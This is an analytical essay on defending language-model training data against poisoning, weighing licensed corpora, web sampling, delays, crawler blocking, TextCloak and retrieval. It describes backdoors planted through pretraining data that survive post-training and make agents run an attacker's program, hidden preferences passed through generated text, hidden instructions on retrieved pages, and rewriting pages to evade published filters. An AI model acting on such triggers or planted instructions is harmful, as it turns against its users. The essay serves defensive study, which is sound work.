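An assistant can explain an odd printer fault only if somebody, often a stranger on a forum, has described it. Developers therefore want text from as many sources as possible. But every source they add gives attackers another place to write, and neither filters nor scans of the finished model reliably find what an attacker has planted. To reduce the risk further, a developer can exclude the open web, take less of it, wait before using it, or let the model look facts up instead of learning them.

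### How well a model does without the open web

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes of text that anyone may reuse, because the owner allows it or no copyright applies. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and program code. The researchers wanted to avoid copyright disputes, not poisoning, but their work also shows what a model loses without most of the web. They trained two 7-billion-weight models, both called Comma, and compared them with models other developers had trained on unlicensed text. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

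| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Everyday situations | School and university subjects | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 72.6 | 40.3 | 27.6 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
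| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

With equal amounts of training, Comma and its competitors have about the same average score. Comma is better at programming and clearly worse at everyday situations, probably because the collection contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. The competitors are also old, released in 2023 and 2024. Qwen3, a newer model with much more training, scores far higher than all of them.

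The supply of text is a bigger obstacle than its quality. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token, as its developers' figures imply. To reach 1 trillion tokens, they repeated many sources six times, and to reach 2 trillion, they repeated some up to 16 times. Qwen3's developers used nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered collection holds.

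Later collections have narrowed the gap for small models. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines mostly reusable text with material generated by other models, for a total of 211 billion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion weights trained on this mixture caught up with one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, although the best web corpus stayed ahead. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a model with 1.8 billion weights, trained only on the Common Pile, that did better than other openly licensed models of its size but worse than models trained on riskier data. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens in German, enough for a model with almost 8 billion weights under the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

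### An open licence is not a security check

An open licence permits people to copy a text but does not show that its author is honest. About 30% of the tokens in Comma's training mixture come from question-and-answer sites, wikis, chat logs and GitHub discussions, where strangers can write. Another 13% is code from public repositories. An attacker can publish poison in these sources under a valid open licence. News sites make up less than 0.04% of the mixture, but they include Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards.

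Repeating a source also repeats any poison in it. Comma's developers trained the model on the question-and-answer sites six times, so they would also have trained it on each planted answer six times. Nobody has tested whether training on one document six times has the same effect as training on six different ones. If it does, 42 planted answers would have about the same effect as the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor.

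A developer could exclude every source the public can write to. By a rough count, removing the wikis, forums, chat logs, code, videos and web pages would leave about 320 billion tokens of the Common Pile, half of them from patents. A model trained on what remained might do well on chemistry, but its training data would contain little program code and few examples of people asking for help.

MixtureVitae has different weaknesses. Part of it comes from existing web corpora, and its developers found reusable pages partly by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA", which an attacker can easily add to a page. The generated text comes from models with permissive licences, but this does not guarantee clean training data. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a model passed on a hidden preference through answers that never mentioned it.

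Buying text from publishers gives a developer a supplier who can sign each delivery and has a reputation to lose. But a developer cannot sign a contract with everyone who has written something online. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from an advocacy group, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot cover most of the content that models are trained on, and that existing deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders.

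### Taking less of the web, or taking it later

A developer who keeps the web can still give trusted sources more weight by repeating them in training. Suppose a corpus contains T tokens of trusted text and U tokens from the open web, k of them poisoned. Showing the model the trusted text w times instead of once lowers the attacker's share from k ÷ (T + U) to k ÷ (wT + U), but the model still reads all k poisoned tokens. This helps against false claims that trusted sources contradict, but does little against a backdoor with an invented trigger, which depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents.

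The other way is to use only a sample of the untrusted pages. If an attacker has placed 2,500 documents and the developer keeps one page in ten, about 250 remain. The attacker needs ten times as many pages for the same effect, but the model also loses nine tenths of the honest forum posts. Graf and colleagues suggest the narrower step of giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

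A developer can also use only pages that are at least a year old and crawl them again before training, to leave out spam that site owners have since deleted. The delay gives researchers time to expose propaganda sites too. But it doesn't remove planted pages that nobody reads or complains about, and it makes the model's knowledge end a year earlier.

| Option | Security gained | Capability lost |
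|---|---|---|
| Only text from known publishers and institutions | Strangers cannot write to the corpus directly | Everyday language, forum advice and much program code; too little text for the largest models |
| Openly licensed text | Anyone can inspect the sources, but strangers can still write to many of them | Everyday knowledge; too little text for the largest models |
| Repeating trusted text more often | Dilutes false claims, but hardly affects backdoors | Little, unless the repetition becomes extreme |
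| Sampling sites where anyone can post | Fewer poisoned documents of every kind | Rare subjects that only forums cover |
| A delay of a year | Time to remove spam and expose hostile sites | Recent knowledge |
| Retrieval instead of training | The operator can delete a bad page at once | Slower answers; the model still has to learn language from a corpus |

Retrieval can replace only some of the training. A model that looks up printer settings doesn't need to have memorised them, but it must be trained on a great deal of text before it can interpret the page it finds.

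### What a published corpus offers auditors and attackers

Some developers publish their sources, filters and training data, which lets outsiders search the corpus for a trigger or trace a model's behaviour to its cause. For example, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) looked for the origin of the phrase "as an AI language model". The phrase does not occur in the Pile, a corpus from 2020, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus. In a data set of instructions for post-training, it occurs between 2,398 and 2,931 times per billion. The version of Dolma used was a stand-in for the model's exact training data, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Outsiders could not make this comparison for a model whose training data is secret.

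Attackers can read the same publications. They can learn which sites a developer uses, run the filters on their own computers and rewrite a page until it passes them. Graf and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that nobody has measured how much this information helps attackers. Their attempt at such rewriting had little effect, which is mildly reassuring.

This suggests that secrecy protects little, because an ordinary-looking page passes many filters anyway. A developer can also limit how much disclosure helps attackers by publishing the data after training has finished. Auditors can then examine everything the model was trained on, and attackers can no longer change it, but this helps only if someone does the auditing. Attackers may still learn something about the next corpus, so the developer could withhold that corpus's sampling rates and collection dates until training on it has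 finished.

### Site owners who block crawlers

Many site owners don't want developers to use their text. They usually object through robots.txt, a file they use to ask crawlers to stay away, though crawlers can ignore the request. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143 crawlers that sites in its sample had newly banned since November 2022, and 71 domains that had banned all robots.

Some developers apply these requests even to pages that Common Crawl saved before the sites made them. The Swiss project *Apertus* (2025) did so and lost more text in English than in other languages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) measured the effect on models with 1.5 billion weights. Removing sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 reduced the corpus by 8%, but the average score on general tests barely changed, at 42.8% without these sites and 42.5% with them.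 Removing another 1,158 news publishers also made almost no difference. In medicine, however, the missing sites did lower the results.

For security, the type of site matters more than the amount of text. The sites that block crawlers are often newspapers, scientific publishers and medical sites, which employ editors, while propagandists want their sites to be crawled. Removing 8% of the corpus raises the share of any poison in the rest by about 9%, and by more in subjects where more of the edited sites block crawlers. Fan and colleagues also found that a model trained without the blocked sites was worse at rejecting facts altered to mislead language models. They suspect that the missing newspaper articles are the reason.

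Blocking doesn't keep an article out of training data if someone else has copied it. With blocking, the share of documents that had a long passage in common with the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. A model may therefore learn a newspaper's reporting from a copy that a stranger can alter.

### Altering text and images so that models learn less

Owners who do not trust crawlers to obey their instructions can alter what they publish. Artists use Nightshade, a program that makes pictures harder for AI systems to learn from through changes that people hardly notice. Text is more difficult to alter unnoticed because readers see every word.

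In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite questions while leaving the answers unchanged. During this training, they repeatedly fine-tuned a second model on the rewritten questions and tested it on normal ones. The rewriting model received a higher reward the worse the second model did, and a penalty if the new wording strayed too far from the original meaning or sounded unnatural. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

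| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Medical exams | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Programming | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Many university subjects | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |

On the first three tests, training on the protected text gave worse results than leaving it out. On the last three, it still helped, but less than the original text did.

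Zhao and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including paraphrasing the text and removing punctuation, but none achieved much. Adversarial training helped most but did not undo the protection. Diluting the protected text with similar clean text didn't work either. When only 20% of the examples were protected, the school science score still fell from 91% to 41%. A perplexity filter would probably fail too, because the protected text was more predictable than the original.

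Some of the drops in score may come from a fragile training set-up and not from anything special about TextCloak's rewriting. In one test with a larger model, adding five random tokens to each question lowered the score from 55.6% to 12.3%, below the 16.5% after TextCloak. The researchers also tested only fine-tuning. Nobody knows whether a few protected pages would have any effect among the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus, or whether the method works on ordinary prose that has no questions and answers.

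Rewriting data to protect it can also harm the owner's readers. Zhao and colleagues suggest this protection for clinical records, and people rated their rewritten examples almost as useful as the originals. But a rewritten record could score as similar in meaning to the original and still contain a wrong dose.

### Poisoning as protest

Other people want to damage the models themselves. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement to flood the internet with misleading material. Its supporters hope that companies will stop taking creative work if their models become unreliable. Some run programs such as the crawler trap Nepenthes, though an open corpus's filters caught most of its pages.

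Spreading random falsehoods about many subjects is unlikely to make a leading model useless. There is far more genuine text on each subject, and the falsehoods don't reinforce one another the way 250 documents about a single trigger do. The companies also filter their data.

TechRadar objects that the harm may reach bystanders, such as the users of AI systems in hospitals, banks and public agencies, which often use narrower data and have fewer checks. This objection is convincing because a protester cannot choose who downloads a false page, and the developers with the weakest filters are more likely to be small groups than the companies the protest is aimed at. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker can fill a larger share of the corpus. A false page also misleads people who read it and assistants that find it in a search.

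These risks are smaller when owners alter only their own work, because a developer can avoid the damage by not collecting that work. Blocking crawlers harms nobody directly, but it is the easiest measure to ignore.

### How large is the risk?

People who consider the danger small can cite the filters and post-training. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary-looking comments without question-and-answer labels made the largest model favour one company 18 percentage points more often. After post-training on clean data, the effect was no longer measurable.

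People who are worried can point to Hu and colleagues, whose agents kept their backdoor through all of post-training. The backdoor worked better in larger models, and ordinary tests did not reveal it. After the more effective trigger, 98.5% of the agents' commands would have downloaded and run the attacker's program, according to another language model that checked them.

The two results are compatible, because clean text counters a small preference between Boeing and Airbus but contains few examples of how to respond to a particular trigger. Dilution is therefore a good reason not to fear that a few pages will change a model's opinions, but it offers little reassurance about backdoors.

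The sceptics' other argument, that nobody has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind on a frontier model, is weaker than it sounds. When Graf and colleagues reviewed earlier work on poisoned pretraining data in 2026, they cited experiments but no such case. But a backdoor could go unreported because an attacker who is saving the trigger for later leaves no victims to investigate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some widely used model contains a planted backdoor, and a 5% chance that somebody would have found and reported it if it did. The absence of any report then lowers the 10% only to about 9.5%.

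A better reason for calm is that most attackers have easier options. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the web must wait a year or more without knowing which models will learn it, while a stolen key or a malicious e-mail can work the same day. This makes the method unattractive to ordinary criminals, but the delay and uncertainty matter less to a government that already runs hundreds of websites and can wait.

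A frontier developer could settle part of the dispute by adding a harmless trigger to its own pretraining data and reporting whether it still works in the finished product. The Gaperon developers have already planted such triggers for research. Until a frontier developer runs this test, it is reasonable to think that any particular model is unlikely to have a backdoor from the web, though nobody can rule one out.

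### A developer choosing a corpus

A developer who wanted to train a general-purpose model on 10 trillion tokens using only the openly licensed text in the Common Pile would have to repeat all of it about 22 times, which would probably make the model much worse. This developer needs the web, and giving it up would improve security less than it seems, because strangers also write much of the openly licensed text.

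The developer should use the web selectively:

- It removes comments, or keeps only a small sample of them, because that takes away the cheapest way in for an attacker without a website.
- It waits several months and leaves out text that has disappeared from the pages since the crawl.
- It excludes known propaganda networks and checks by hand the largest sites in each language with little text.
- It does not repeat sources where anyone can post, however good they are on average.
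- It publishes the sources and a searchable copy of the data after training, as far as copyright allows.

These steps remove some useful text but leave most of the corpus intact. They also make it easier to find the cause of any backdoor discovered later, but they do not justify telling customers that the model has not been poisoned.

By contrast, a developer building a smaller model for law or science can leave out forums, wikis and general web pages altogether. Court decisions, research papers and government documents cover most of what such a model needs, and Comma did well on scientific questions. The model will be worse at small talk and household advice, which its users can accept.

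### The help desk choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval

The help-desk team wants its assistant to answer questions using about 2,000 web pages on printers and laptops, mostly from manufacturers. The team can fine-tune the model on these pages or add them to the store that the assistant searches.

Retrieval is easier to poison in one respect, because a single false page can determine the answer to a question if it ranks first. The fine-tuning experiments needed several dozen poisoned examples to create a reliable backdoor. The assistant also reads any hidden instruction on a page each time it opens that page.

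The team should still choose retrieval, because it can delete a false page in a minute but would have to retrain a fine-tuned model. The retrieval log also shows which page an answer came from. Printer drivers change several times a year, and replacing a page takes much less work than fine-tuning the model again. The team should keep the limits on the assistant's accounts whichever method it chooses.

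The assistant should not open these pages live, since their owners, or somebody who has taken over a site, could change them after the team approves them. The team can save its own copies and let the assistant search only those. At a minute per page, reading all 2,000 takes one person about 33 hours. Software can then compare the copies with the originals every month, so that somebody reads only what has changed.

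Fine-tuning is still useful for teaching the assistant how to word an answer or fill in a form, and the company's own approved tickets are better for that than web pages. Forum posts stay out of the store unless a staff member has tried the advice. An employee with a rare fault that only one stranger has described will have to wait for the help desk to look it up.
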